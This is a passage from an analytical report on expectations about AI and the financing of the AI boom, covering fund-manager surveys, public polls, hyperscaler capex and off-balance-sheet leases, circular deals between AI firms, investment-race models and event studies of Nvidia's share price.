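A manager who puts the chance of an AI crash at 5% can still call it the biggest tail risk. In November 2025 the bank also asked whether AI stocks were already in a bubble, which is much closer to what a buyer of those shares wants to know.

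### What "net" means

The net share who think firms are overinvesting is the share who say firms invest too much minus the share who say too little. If 50 of 100 managers say too much, 12 say too little and 38 say about right, the net figure is 38%. It would also be 38% if 38 said too much and nobody said too little.

Press reports often drop the word "net". Futurism presents February's 35% as a simple share of managers and calls it a record. But 35% could not be a record if a majority already held this view in November 2025, as Asianet Newsable reports. Most likely, 35% is a net figure, and the November "majority" meant only that more managers said "too much" than "too little".

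Some reports also change the question. Mint writes that a net 38% of managers believe companies are overinvesting in AI, whereas Globes describes a question about capital spending in general. Most managers probably had AI in mind, but the "record" comes from comparing their answers with earlier years' opinions about quite different kinds of investment.

The rise from 35% to 38% is also too small to mean much. If the managers were a random sample who split 50–12 as in the example, chance alone could move the net figure by about ten points either way. The share who want firms to spend more fell from 29% to 16% in a year, which is harder to explain by chance.

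"Net overweight" works the same way. Suppose technology makes up 30% of the index that clients judge a fund against. A fund with 35% in technology is overweight, and one with 25% is underweight. If 40 of 100 managers are overweight and 28 are underweight, the net overweight is 12%. The figure counts managers rather than money. A manager who cuts technology from 45% to 31% of a fund still counts as overweight, while one who cuts it from 31% to 29% becomes underweight and lowers the net figure by two points.

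The net overweight in technology fell from 37% to 12% in November 2026, the steepest monthly drop since June 2006, according to Mint. By this measure, managers still favoured technology more than they had in February, when Liberal.gr put the figure at 5%. They were partly reacting to prices, since chip shares had lost about a quarter of their value since early October.

The same survey found that 52% of managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a capex cut within six months, up from 30% in October. As with LEAP's question about scenarios, this share is not a probability, because all the managers might answer yes if each thought the chance was 55%.

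The words "at least one" matter as well. Suppose each of five hyperscalers has a 14% chance of announcing a cut, independently of the others. The chance that at least one announces a cut is then 1 − 0.86⁵, or 53%. A manager could expect a cut somewhere and still think that any given company will very probably not announce one. Readers can check this forecast in mid-May 2027, which they can't do with an opinion about a bubble.

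### Fearing a bubble without fearing a recession

The answers from November 2026 look contradictory. An AI bubble was the most common choice of biggest risk, but only 3% of managers expected a "hard landing", or recession, in the next 12 months. Their funds held just 3.6% of their assets in cash, the obvious refuge for someone who expects prices to fall. Kommersant adds that managers who were overweight in shares outnumbered those who were underweight by 41 percentage points. (Teleborsa calls 3.6% a record low for cash, but Euro2day's *BofA* gives 3.2% for January.)

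Part of the explanation is that these figures combine the answers of different managers. Two thirds did not name a bubble, and they may be the ones holding the least cash. AI shares can also fall a long way without causing a recession, and a manager who distrusts them can buy other shares instead of holding cash. When asked which asset would do best in 2027, 36% of managers chose shares outside the US and 24% chose US shares.

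Fund managers also have a professional reason to own shares they consider overpriced. Suppose technology is 30% of the index and a worried manager holds only 20%. If technology shares rise by 40% in a year and everything else rises by 5%, the index gains 15.5% and the fund gains 12%. A manager who is right about the bubble but two years early may lose many clients before the crash. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, has made a similar argument to investors. InvestorDaily's *BlackRock and UBS remain bullish on AI for 2026* reports its view that "underweighting AI has been costly" and that underweighting may bring little benefit even if AI disappoints. A fund's AI shares are therefore weak evidence that its manager thinks they are good value.

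Bank of America treats cash below 4% as a signal to sell, because it suggests that optimistic investors have little money left to buy with. Globes' *מנהלי הקרנות אופטימיים, אך נתון אחד מסמן שהשווקים עומדים לרדת* quotes Elias Galou, one of the bank's strategists, on the 25 years to December 2025. When cash fell to 3.6% or less, world shares lost 2% on average over the next four weeks but were flat over eight. The signal is therefore little help to someone deciding whether to own AI shares for years.

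*Why fund managers are ‘uber-bullish’ despite AI concerns* (Baxter, 2026) had already described this contradiction in February, when managers were at their most optimistic since June 2021 even though a record number thought companies were overinvesting.

### Investors and strategists who see no bubble

*Investors back energy providers over big tech for 2026 AI bets* (CNA, January 2026) reported that only 7% of respondents to a BlackRock survey believed AI was a market bubble. The survey took place on 26 November 2025, within weeks of the Bank of America survey in which 53% saw a bubble in AI stocks.

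BlackRock's *Investment Directions 2026* (2026) shows why the two figures differ so much. BlackRock asked clients in Europe, the Middle East and Africa where they saw the most compelling opportunities to increase their exposure to AI. Each of the 732 responses could include several answers. Energy providers appeared in 54% of them, infrastructure in 37% and the largest US technology companies in 20%. The 7% chose "None of the above - I believe the AI theme is a bubble".

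A client who thought Nvidia was greatly overpriced but power companies were cheap would have chosen energy and would not have been counted in the 7%. That figure is best read as the share of clients who saw a bubble and thought nothing related to AI was worth buying. Many more may have doubted the big technology companies, which only a fifth of respondents chose.

BlackRock also points out that its clients said they were becoming less bullish during 2025 while investors put a record $2.3 trillion into exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that people can buy and sell like shares. But the opinions came from people at BlackRock's client webinars, while the money came from investors worldwide, so the cautious people may not have been the buyers. A January 2026 poll in BlackRock's *European Portfolio Insights Q4 2025* (2026) is better evidence because it covered both the attitudes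 and the investments of the same clients. They reported adding to their shares, though the largest group, 44%, described their attitude to risk as "neutral".

Strategists at the large banks are more optimistic than the fund managers. According to Mint, in November 2026 Goldman Sachs forecast a 17% rise in the S&P 500 to 8,700 over the next 12 months, and Morgan Stanley wrote that the AI spending boom could make 2027 "the year to embrace risk". *BlackRock-Kapitalmarktausblick 2027* (2026) recommends holding more US shares than the index does, but leaves open whether companies are building AI infrastructure at the right scale and speed.

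These outlooks are consistent with the claim that AI is a bubble. A bubble can grow for another year, in which case Goldman's forecast would be right and its clients would own shares that were even more overpriced. A single target of 8,700 also does not show how uncertain the strategists are, and an investor should want to know what chance they give to a fall of 30%. Goldman also has a reason to be optimistic, because it is the lead bank on Anthropic's share sale.

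Pessimistic strategists have not done better lately. In December 2025, Globes reported that Bank of America's forecast of 7,100 for the S&P 500 at the end of 2026 was among the most pessimistic from the big banks. On 4 December 2026, the index was about 3% above that forecast.

### Small investors

There is much less evidence about small investors. On the day Nvidia published its results in November 2026, Asianet Newsable reported that sentiment on Stocktwits, a social network for traders, was "extremely bullish" on Nvidia and "bullish" on a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100. The professionals had just cut their technology holdings.

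Posts about Nvidia on a trading site are weak evidence that small investors were buying what the professionals were selling. People who write these posts are more likely than other small investors to own the stock. The readings also covered a single day, and they measured what people wrote rather than what they bought. Records of purchases by individual investors would be far better evidence.

### Anthropic's staff and the US public

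*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the expectations of Anthropic's staff with those of US adults. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults in August 2026, and Anthropic polled 1,334 of its own staff.

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, describes how the 39% was measured. The question was whether AI would be technically able to do the work, regardless of whether anyone would use it. The public could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. The percentages exclude these people. Counting them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34% of everyone asked. Staff could not answer "don't know", though they could skip questions. The public sample also came from an online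 panel that people choose to join, which leaves out Americans who do not use the internet.

NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that the share rose from 39% to 44% when Morning Consult repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults. With samples this large, chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Between the two surveys, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which may have changed some minds.

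Anthropic's staff and the public largely agree about what AI can do now but disagree about how fast it will improve. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thinks AI can already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. Depending on the task, 19% to 40% of the public think AI will never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of staff. The public members of the LEAP panel were similarly cautious about how soon AI would complete eight-hour software tasks.

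On average, Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while US workers expect 28%. Having a technical job and using AI often account for only part of this gap. Americans in computing, engineering and science who use AI regularly expect 40%, which closes 12 of the 47 points. Like the labs' leaders, Anthropic's staff see unreleased models but have a financial stake in the company, and they also chose to work at an AI lab. The survey can't separate these possible explanations.

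Even the public's expectations imply a large market, since 28% of the $16 trillion that US employers spend on labour each year is about $4.5 trillion. But without sales abroad or entirely new products, AI companies could reach Van Nieuwerburgh's September requirement of $3.7 trillion a year only by collecting more than 80% of that $4.5 trillion, which would leave customers little reason to switch to AI.

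IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* reports growth in US output in 2030 of 5.4% for the median member of the public and 17.1% for the median member of staff, compared with actual growth of 2.2% last year. The researchers calculated the 2030 figures by putting people's answers about AI into Anthropic's own economic model. Someone who answered that AI would do a quarter of their job may never have imagined growth of 5.4%, and a different model would turn the same answer into a different number.

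### What the public worries about

Tech Trenches' *Everyone Hates AI. Half of Them Use It* cites a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 9% were more excited than concerned. The 9% was the lowest since Pew began asking in 2021. A month earlier, the polling company Gallup found that 52% of US workers used AI at work at least a few times a year. Because the two surveys were separate, they can't show how many of the people who are concerned about AI also use it at work.

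An Elon University poll is more useful here because the same people answered questions about both. In August 2026, 83% of 1,158 US adults expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, according to Dünya's *Yapay zekâ daha çok işi yok edecek mi?* (2026). The figure was 80% among those who had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT in the past week, so using AI seems to do little to reduce this worry.

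These polls cover AI's effects on people's lives, not whether AI shares are overpriced, so gloomy answers don't show that the public believes there is a bubble. People who fear that AI will take their jobs must think it will be good enough to do them, which is closer to the optimists' view of capability than to the sceptics'. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a poll of more than 7,300 adults that covered growth and jobs separately. Respondents who expected AI to speed up economic growth outnumbered those who did not by 10 percentage points, but those who did not expect it to create more jobs outnumbered those who did by 30.4 points.

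Public hostility could reduce AI companies' profits even if the public is right about growth. Voters who expect to lose their jobs may support taxes on AI or limits on its use, and local opponents have already blocked or delayed data centres. A forecast of AI revenue that assumes favourable policy is therefore riskier than it would be if the public expected to share in the gains.

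## Tracing how expectations become spending and debt

It takes several contracts to get from a lab's forecast to a finished data centre, and each one makes the forecast more expensive to abandon. A company that has signed a 20-year lease on a data centre owes rent even if it changes its mind about AI, whereas a fund manager can sell AI shares in a day. The contracts also determine who loses money if the forecast is wrong.

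### From a forecast to a building

If a lab expects an extra $1 of yearly revenue in 2029, it will need about 58 cents of computing a year at Anthropic's third-quarter ratio. In the earlier campus example, $41 billion of construction and equipment had to bring in $8.9 billion a year in rent, so 58 cents of yearly rent pays for about $2.70 of buildings and chips. Each dollar of expected yearly revenue therefore leads to about $2.70 of investment, most of it made before the customers arrive.

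This means investment depends on how fast demand grows, not on how large it is. If a lab's expected revenue rises from $10 billion to $20 billion and then to $30 billion, its suppliers invest about $27 billion for each increase. If revenue then stays at $30 billion, they only have to replace old equipment, even though no customer has left.

An AI lab can revise its forecast freely until it signs a multi-year contract with a cloud company. According to Világgazdaság's *Egymásnak adják a milliárdokat az AI-óriások* (2026), OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to add $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon. It had already promised to buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft. Together these contracts equal nearly eight years of OpenAI's revenue at November's pace. Amazon and Microsoft can collect the full amount only if OpenAI has the money, so they are still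 relying on its forecast.

The cloud company then commits to leasing buildings, often years before they open. Wachter and Wachter report that Microsoft's leases that were signed but had not yet started rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. The developer borrows against such a lease, and lenders agree because the tenant has a good credit rating. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating, so Van Nieuwerburgh describes them as effectively renting the hyperscalers' creditworthiness. Once the chips arrive, their owner can recover their cost only by using them, renting them out or reselling them.

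The customers whose demand is supposed to pay for this investment have made the smallest commitments. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) explains that some businesses commit to a minimum yearly spend on cloud computing, but many pay by the hour. Anthropic's purchases and leases due in the year to September 2027 are more than six times the contracted sales it had yet to deliver as of June 2026.

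### What the hyperscalers spend and borrow

The table gives capex in billions of dollars. The figures through 2025, and Oracle's for 2026, come from Wachter and Wachter. The other plans for 2026 come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) and include the changes that companies announced in October.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 220 |
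| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 785–805 |

Microsoft's jump in 2026 is partly due to a change in the period covered, because its earlier figures are for fiscal years that end in June. Even so, the five companies plan to spend about five times as much in 2026 as they did in 2022.

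The four largest spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 22% from the second. That brought their total since January to over $515 billion, so their plans for the full year leave at most $225 billion for the fourth quarter. Either growth is about to slow sharply or the plans are too low. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October, but Fitzgerald reports that the company blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies, not weaker demand.

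Projections in the September version of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper show the five companies' capex exceeding their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026. Bank of America expects the gap to widen. It estimates that hyperscalers' capex could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, leaving them about $163 billion short of cash, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. That implies operating cash flow of about $1,000 billion, with capex at about 116% of that amount.

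Borrowing fills part of the gap. The hyperscalers issued just over $100 billion of bonds in 2025, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). They issued $218 billion in the first nine months of 2026, LaC News24 reports, and Goldman Sachs expects their debt to grow by another $400 billion in 2027.

Much of what the companies owe is not in bonds. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, the rating agency Moody's found in early 2026 that hyperscalers had about $970 billion of lease commitments, $660 billion of which did not appear on their balance sheets. Press reports often mix such commitments with spending, plans and even valuations.

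| Amount | What it is | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Over $515 billion | Capex of the four largest, January to September 2026 | Already spent |
| $720–740 billion | Their capex for all of 2026 | A plan that they can still change |
| $970 billion | Hyperscalers' leases | A commitment to pay over many years |
| $250 billion | OpenAI's purchases from Microsoft | A commitment that depends on OpenAI's finances |
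| $50 billion | Amazon's investment in OpenAI | $15 billion at first, the rest under conditions |
| $100 billion | Nvidia's 2025 plan to invest in OpenAI | A letter of intent |
| $135 billion | Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, October 2025 | A valuation, not a payment |

Adding these amounts together could count the same money twice. If OpenAI pays Microsoft $10 billion and Microsoft spends it on chips, the $10 billion appears in two rows. Nvidia's proposed $100 billion investment never became a binding commitment. In November 2025 Nvidia told its shareholders there was "no assurance" of a final agreement, according to Global Finance's *AI’s Financial Circle Game*. Flash.gr's *Keiretsu* describes later reports of a $30 billion investment instead.

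### Who bears the risk at Hyperion

Meta's Hyperion project in Louisiana shows how a company can use a data centre without owning most of it or borrowing the money itself. The campus will draw about 2 GW and cost around $30 billion. Meta sold 80% of the project to funds run by Blue Owl, a private-credit firm, for about $2.5 billion and kept the other 20%. The joint venture, called Beignet, is a special-purpose vehicle, meaning a company that exists only to own one project, and it raised $27 billion of debt in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds.

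Debt therefore pays for about 90% of the project. Lenders would not normally accept so much debt on an empty building, but the rating agency S&P gave these bonds an A+, one notch below Meta's own rating. highyieldharry explains in *Credit's role in the AI Buildout* that the rating depends on Meta's obligations to pay rent to Beignet.

Meta has agreed to five successive four-year leases, starting in 2029, but can leave at the end of each one. If it leaves, Beignet sells the property, and Meta must pay any shortfall below a guaranteed minimum price. MBI Deep Dives' *The coming debt deluge?* reports that this guarantee covers the first 16 years. Meta also bears much of the construction risk. According to findvalue23's *Study*, it must pay rent even if the building is late, though it gets credits later, and it covers costs beyond 105% of the budget.

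Suppose Meta leaves in 2033, when Beignet still owes $24 billion and the guaranteed minimum is $25 billion (both dollar figures are invented). The table shows who would lose.

| Outcome | Meta pays | Lenders | Left for the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| The campus sells for $30 billion | Nothing | Get everything back | $6 billion |
| It sells for $15 billion | $10 billion | Get everything back | $1 billion |
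| It sells for $15 billion and Meta can't pay | Nothing | Lose $9 billion | Nothing |

Meta therefore bears most of the loss from an ordinary fall in demand. Lenders lose only if Meta is also in serious trouble, or if the campus loses its value after the guarantee ends. These risks are linked, because a collapse in AI demand large enough to damage Meta would also make a 2 GW data centre hard to sell.

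Meta's own exposure is probably much larger than the guarantee. Van Nieuwerburgh later estimated that 2 GW of buildings and power infrastructure cost about $26 billion, and the computing equipment to fill them another $56 billion. The $30 billion project therefore seems to exclude most of the chips, which hyperscalers usually buy with their own money.

Beignet pays 6.58% interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the higher rate adds over $5 billion in interest over the life of the debt, and Meta ultimately pays this through its rent. In return, Meta keeps the future rent and the guarantee off its balance sheet, even though it will have to pay one or the other. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks the benefit to Meta's share price far outweighs the extra interest. But the main terms are public, so the share price benefits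 only if investors look at Meta's reported debt and ignore what it owes through Beignet.

The BIS calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing" because they work like debt but stay mostly outside the company's accounts. They aren't necessarily reckless, since a lease that Meta can leave every four years is useful when nobody knows how much computing the company will need in 2037.

### Why neoclouds are the most exposed

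A neocloud has no income from a search engine or online shop to repay its lenders if computing rents fall. Suppose it buys $10 billion of chips with $8 billion of debt, which it repays over five years at 10% interest. It owes $2.1 billion a year. If it earns $3.5 billion in rent and spends $0.9 billion on electricity and staff, it has $2.6 billion left, which is enough to pay. If rents fall by 20%, it has only $1.9 billion left and is $0.2 billion short. A hyperscaler could cover that shortfall with a few days of advertising sales.

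Neoclouds may also lose business first. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that hyperscalers can respond to weaker demand by moving work from rented data centres to their own. Suppose a hyperscaler uses 10 GW of its own capacity and rents 2 GW from neoclouds. If its needs fall by 10%, to 10.8 GW, it can keep its own data centres full and rent only 0.8 GW, a 60% cut in what it rents from neoclouds. Long contracts delay this, but a neocloud is still exposed if its contracts end before it has repaid its debt.

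Chips are also worse collateral than buildings because they go out of date much faster. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) reports that the remaining weaknesses in data-centre finance include chips that lose value faster than their leases run and projects whose income does not cover their debt payments. It also reports that bond sales like Hyperion's have made refinancing less of a worry, but this mostly helps the largest hyperscalers.

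Nvidia has given CoreWeave some protection by agreeing to buy, until April 2032, capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to anyone else. Világgazdaság values the agreement at $6.3 billion or more. Nvidia would have to pay when demand for computing was weak, and its own chip sales would be falling then too.

Oracle is a hyperscaler, but its finances are closer to a neocloud's than to Alphabet's. Its forecast capex of $65 billion for 2026 nearly equals its $67 billion of revenue in the latest fiscal year. Banks struggled to sell $38 billion of debt for an Oracle campus on good terms, according to Powerloom's *The First Fissures*, and Oracle then announced it would raise $50 billion by selling shares and bonds.

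The neoclouds are still a small part of the boom. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the AI company xAI and four neoclouds together spent $38 billion on capex in 2025, a tenth of what the hyperscalers spent. If the neoclouds failed, their lenders would suffer, but most AI data centres belong to other companies and would keep running.

### Circular financing

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on the chipmaker's chips, which cost $2.5 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and $7.5 billion of profit before other costs and tax, and it owns a stake in the lab. But its cash has fallen by the $2.5 billion it spent making the chips, because the lab paid for them with the money the chipmaker had invested.

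If the lab succeeds, the chipmaker has exchanged chips that cost $2.5 billion to make for a valuable stake. If the lab fails, the chipmaker writes off its $10 billion stake, which turns the earlier profit of $7.5 billion into an overall loss of $2.5 billion. Investors face a larger danger if they mistake the $7.5 billion for evidence of lasting demand. If they pay ten times earnings for it, the deal adds $75 billion to the chipmaker's market value.

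The real deals involve more companies. According to Liu and Mishra in *Who's paying whom?*, Nvidia is putting $30 billion into OpenAI and guaranteeing up to $105 billion for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio. It has also bought $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares. The guarantee could cost Nvidia much more than the investments. It costs little as long as demand is strong, so it is easy to overlook when adding up the money invested.

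An October 2026 BIS bulletin on 1,246 companies estimated that AI firms get over half of their funding from one another. Boursorama's *L'IA se finance à 55% en circuit fermé* gives the exact share as 55.2%, but not all of this funding was circular. The BIS economists counted a deal as circular if the investor and the firm also did business with each other during the period studied. Only 16.1% of deals between AI firms met this definition, but they made up 46.4% of the value.

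Multiplying 55.2% by 46.4% suggests that circular deals provided about a quarter of all the funding. The suppliers' own share was smaller, because the bulletin counts an entire funding round as circular even if the supplier provided only part of it. If Nvidia puts $1 billion into a $10 billion round, all $10 billion counts. The definition also doesn't require the firm to spend the money on the investor's products.

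Defenders of these arrangements usually describe them as ordinary vendor finance, in which a supplier helps a customer pay for its products. A supplier can see how much computing a lab uses, so it may judge the lab's prospects better than a bank can. Customers also invest in their suppliers to secure scarce parts such as memory chips. Hindustan Times' *The interlinked AI business empire and its economics* explains that such arrangements can solve real problems between firms and are not necessarily a Ponzi scheme.

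Financial ties between suppliers and customers are unusually common in AI. Boursorama reports that one partner owns shares in the other in 3.3% of supplier relationships across a broad sample of US firms, whereas 15.2% of relationships in computing and infrastructure also involve funding. The bulletin also mentions the telecoms equipment makers Lucent and Nortel, which lent customers money to buy their equipment before the crash of the early 2000s.

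When a supplier finances its customer, the most important question is whether the customer could have paid without that money. Anthropic's revenue exceeds its computing bill, so its purchases don't depend entirely on new investment. OpenAI's losses are so large that investors are paying for much of its growth, although its customers' payments reached $2 billion a month by March 2026. Vendor finance is therefore a reason to discount suppliers' reported sales to OpenAI more heavily than their sales to Anthropic.

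### Why firms build more than they expect to need

A company can sensibly build more than its own median forecast of demand requires, because too little capacity may cost it more than too much. If each unit of shortage costs s and each idle unit costs i, the company should build enough to cover demand with probability:

s / (s + i)

Suppose a company wastes $1 on each unit of computing that sits idle and loses $3 of profit for each unit it lacks, because customers go to a rival. It should build enough to have a 75% chance of meeting demand. If its median forecast is 10 GW and it sees a 25% chance that demand will exceed 14 GW, it should build 14 GW. It will then probably have idle data centres, even though its decision was good. Anthropic's short-notice rentals in the third quarter show how expensive a shortage can be.

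Companies also spend money so that they can build later if demand is strong. Suppose a site and a power connection cost $0.5 billion, and there is a 30% chance that demand will be strong enough for a campus there to earn $4 billion more than it costs. The site is worth buying because the expected gain is 30% of $4 billion, or $1.2 billion, which is more than the $0.5 billion price. But the company will probably never build on it. A land purchase is therefore much weaker evidence of expected demand than an order for chips.

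Rivalry can raise spending further. The Economist's *What if the AI investment boom faces a chill that shocks markets* describes the view that a firm that spends slowly and cautiously may as well not spend at all. A textbook model of a contest shows how costly this can become. Suppose n companies compete for a single prize, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If nobody can gain by changing plans alone, then:

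each company's spending = prize × (n − 1) / n²

Five companies competing for a prize of $1,000 billion would spend $160 billion each, or $800 billion in total. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning, so its expected profit is $40 billion. If each spent $10 billion instead, their chances would be the same and each could expect a profit of $190 billion. But if four companies spent $10 billion each, the fifth could spend $160 billion, raise its chance of winning to 80% and expect a profit of $640 billion. The high spending in this example doesn't depend on any company overestimating the prize or its own chances.

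*The AI investment race* (2026), by the BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, applies a more realistic version to AI. Every firm's investment improves the technology, but a few firms collect most of the rewards, and firms can finance the race with debt and circular deals. Using data from company accounts and published deals, the paper estimates that firms invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society. The estimate rises to about three times when demand responds less to lower prices, because extra capacity then brings in few new uses and firms mostly compete for the same sales.

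These figures come from a model and don't measure waste directly. They also compare spending with what would be best for society, while a share buyer cares about the profit of one company. A company may overspend by society's standards and still win the race. But an investor who owns shares in all five companies bears the cost of all their spending, and should worry more about these figures than someone who is confident of picking the winner.

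The Business Times' *AI investment race could turn debt-fuelled boom to bust* quotes Rungcharoenkitkul as saying that potential demand for AI is "clearly vast". But each new data centre raises the productivity that AI has to deliver to pay for all of them. In the model, larger booms end in deeper busts, and the rush to invest early makes a bust more likely.

In a separate model from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms race to build AGI once the market is large enough, even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. Heavy spending on AI is therefore not proof that companies expect to be better off for having built AGI.

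### How a funding cut could slow AI progress

Forecasts of AI capability usually assume that computing power will keep growing, which requires investors to keep paying for it. Wachter and Wachter cite Amodei's expectation that infrastructure spending across the industry will reach "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029". Using Amodei's forecasts to justify that spending is partly circular, because the forecasts depend on the spending happening.

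If investors lost confidence, the labs would have less computing power, progress would slow, and the investors' doubts would look more reasonable. The size of this effect depends on how much progress comes from computing power. Suppose the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 14 points a year, half because computing power doubles each year and half because algorithms improve. If firms buy only half as many new chips, computing power grows by 50%, which is about 0.58 of a doubling. The score then rises by about 11 points instead of 14.

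Under the earlier revenue formula, in which revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points, a 50% cut in chip purchases would mean that revenue multiplies by 5.5 in a year instead of 8.6. The extra revenue that new data centres are built to earn would be 41% lower. That would justify a cut of only 41%, so investors would have a reason to restore some of the funding.

If all 14 points come from computing power instead, the score rises by about 8 points and the extra revenue is 67% lower. Investors' 50% cut would then seem too small, so they would cut again. The formula is too unreliable to predict actual revenue, but the example shows how a funding scare can cause the slowdown that investors feared when most progress comes from more computing power. AI can recover from a scare if most progress comes from better algorithms.

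METR's investigation of Anthropic found that faster growth in training compute did not explain why progress there had sped up, which is somewhat reassuring. But it doesn't show that progress would continue if computing power stopped growing, because researchers also need chips to test new algorithms. A cut in orders in early 2027 might not affect models much until 2028, because labs would still have their existing chips, and data centres already under construction would still open. Investors could mistake that delay for evidence that progress no longer depended on their investment.

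### How losses could spread

BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) warns that if returns disappoint, lenders and investors could pull back suddenly, and the boom could turn into a long slump in investment. The construction and engineering firms that build data centres would be among the first to suffer, because they have weaker finances than the hyperscalers. A company that both supplies and invests in a lab would lose money on both its sales to the lab and its shares in it.

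Private credit funds, which lend to companies directly instead of through banks, could spread the losses further. In five years they have quadrupled their lending to the AI and information technology sectors, to about 15% of their portfolios. Even without an AI bust, savers were already asking to withdraw their money from some funds. If AI loans went bad, the funds might lend less to small and medium-sized firms that have nothing to do with AI. This would also affect banks and insurers, which lend to the funds or invest in them.

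Expectations affect ordinary households more directly through share prices. The BIS points out that Americans hold more of their wealth in shares than in past decades, so a crash could make them cut their spending more sharply. A crash would also hurt investors abroad, since US companies make up about 64% of a leading index of world shares.

Even shares in property companies that own data centres no longer offer much protection from a fall in the stock market. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that these shares used to move about half as much as the US market and now move about as much. When the market falls by 20%, they should therefore fall by about 20% on average, rather than 10%.

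Other institutions have given similar warnings. Flash.gr reports that in October 2026 the International Monetary Fund studied 14 large circular deals and concluded that the links between AI firms could amplify a shock if revenue or productivity fell short of expectations. Liu and Mishra report that the Reserve Bank of Australia sees "pockets" of riskier companies that rely on opaque or circular funding. The bank named a change in sentiment about AI investment as one possible trigger for a market fall.

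None of these institutions gave a probability, so nobody can score their warnings as forecasts. They are mostly concerned with how bad a bust would be rather than how likely it is. The BIS could therefore judge the risks moderate in January and still describe a severe chain of losses in June. Even an investor who sees only a 10% chance of a bust has reason to care about that chain, because a diversified portfolio might hold the data centre's bonds, the chipmaker's shares and a fund that lends to the neocloud, and all three could lose value at once.

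## Measuring how AI news moves share prices

Share prices can change within minutes of a piece of news, long before spending or revenue does. But many things affect a share price on a given day, so economists use event studies to estimate how much of the change came from one piece of news. Interpreting the result also takes care, because AI shares can fall on good news about AI as well as bad.

### The steps of an event study

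MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, sets out the standard procedure. The researcher chooses the news and an event window, the days over which to measure the price. The next step is to estimate the normal return, which is what the share would have earned without the news. The abnormal return is the difference:

abnormal return = actual return − normal return

The normal return usually comes from a simple model of how the share moves with the market:

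normal return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's average return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly the share responds to the market. Researchers often estimate both from the 120 trading days before the event. Suppose α is 0.1% and β is 1.5. If the market falls by 1%, the share's normal return is −1.4%, so a 5% fall in the share is an abnormal return of −3.6%. A newly listed company has no price history, so researchers set α to 0 and β to 1, which makes the abnormal return the share's return minus the market's.

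Event studies detect the effect of news much more reliably over short periods. MacKinlay considers news that moves 50 companies' shares by 1%, when each share's daily abnormal return typically varies by about 4%. A standard test would detect the effect 94% of the time with daily returns, 35% with weekly returns and only 12% with monthly ones, because longer periods contain more unrelated news. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal from an event study of one day but very little from one of a two-month sell-off.

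### An example: the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive

On 12 November 2026 Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang had resigned, after reports about personal relationships had raised national-security concerns. International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Sinks 8% to $159 After Jensen Huang Resigns* reports that the shares were down 8.2% that morning, at $159.52 against a previous close of $173.73. The S&P 500 was down about 0.6%. Subtracting the market's return gives an abnormal return of −7.6%, or about $320 billion of Nvidia's value. If Nvidia's β were 2, the normal return would be −1.2% and the abnormal return −7.0%, so the choice of model matters little for a move this large.

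The event also affects the market's return, though. If Nvidia makes up 7% of the S&P 500, its own fall lowered the index by almost 0.6%, which accounts for its whole decline. In that case, the rest of the market was flat, and Nvidia's abnormal return was the full −8.2%.

The time of measurement matters far more. Nvidia's shares opened 13% lower, according to Gulf News' *Shock move*. Mint's *Nvidia stock plunges 14% to over one-year low as Jensen Huang quits* reports a 14.3% fall, while the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia shares tumble after Jensen Huang resigns as CEO* (2026) reports a fall of only 5% by early afternoon. A researcher who decides in advance to use closing prices can't pick the largest of these figures.

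Even the right window can miss part of the effect if investors already expect the news. Before the announcement, one Nvidia shareholder told Reuters that the market was starting to treat Huang's departure as the likely outcome, and Gulf News reports that the company had already lost about $450 billion since the first reports. Suppose a share is worth $200 if the chief executive stays and $160 if he leaves. If investors see a 60% chance that he will leave, the share trades at $176. His resignation then lowers the price by only 9%, to $160, although his departure reduces the company's value by 20%.

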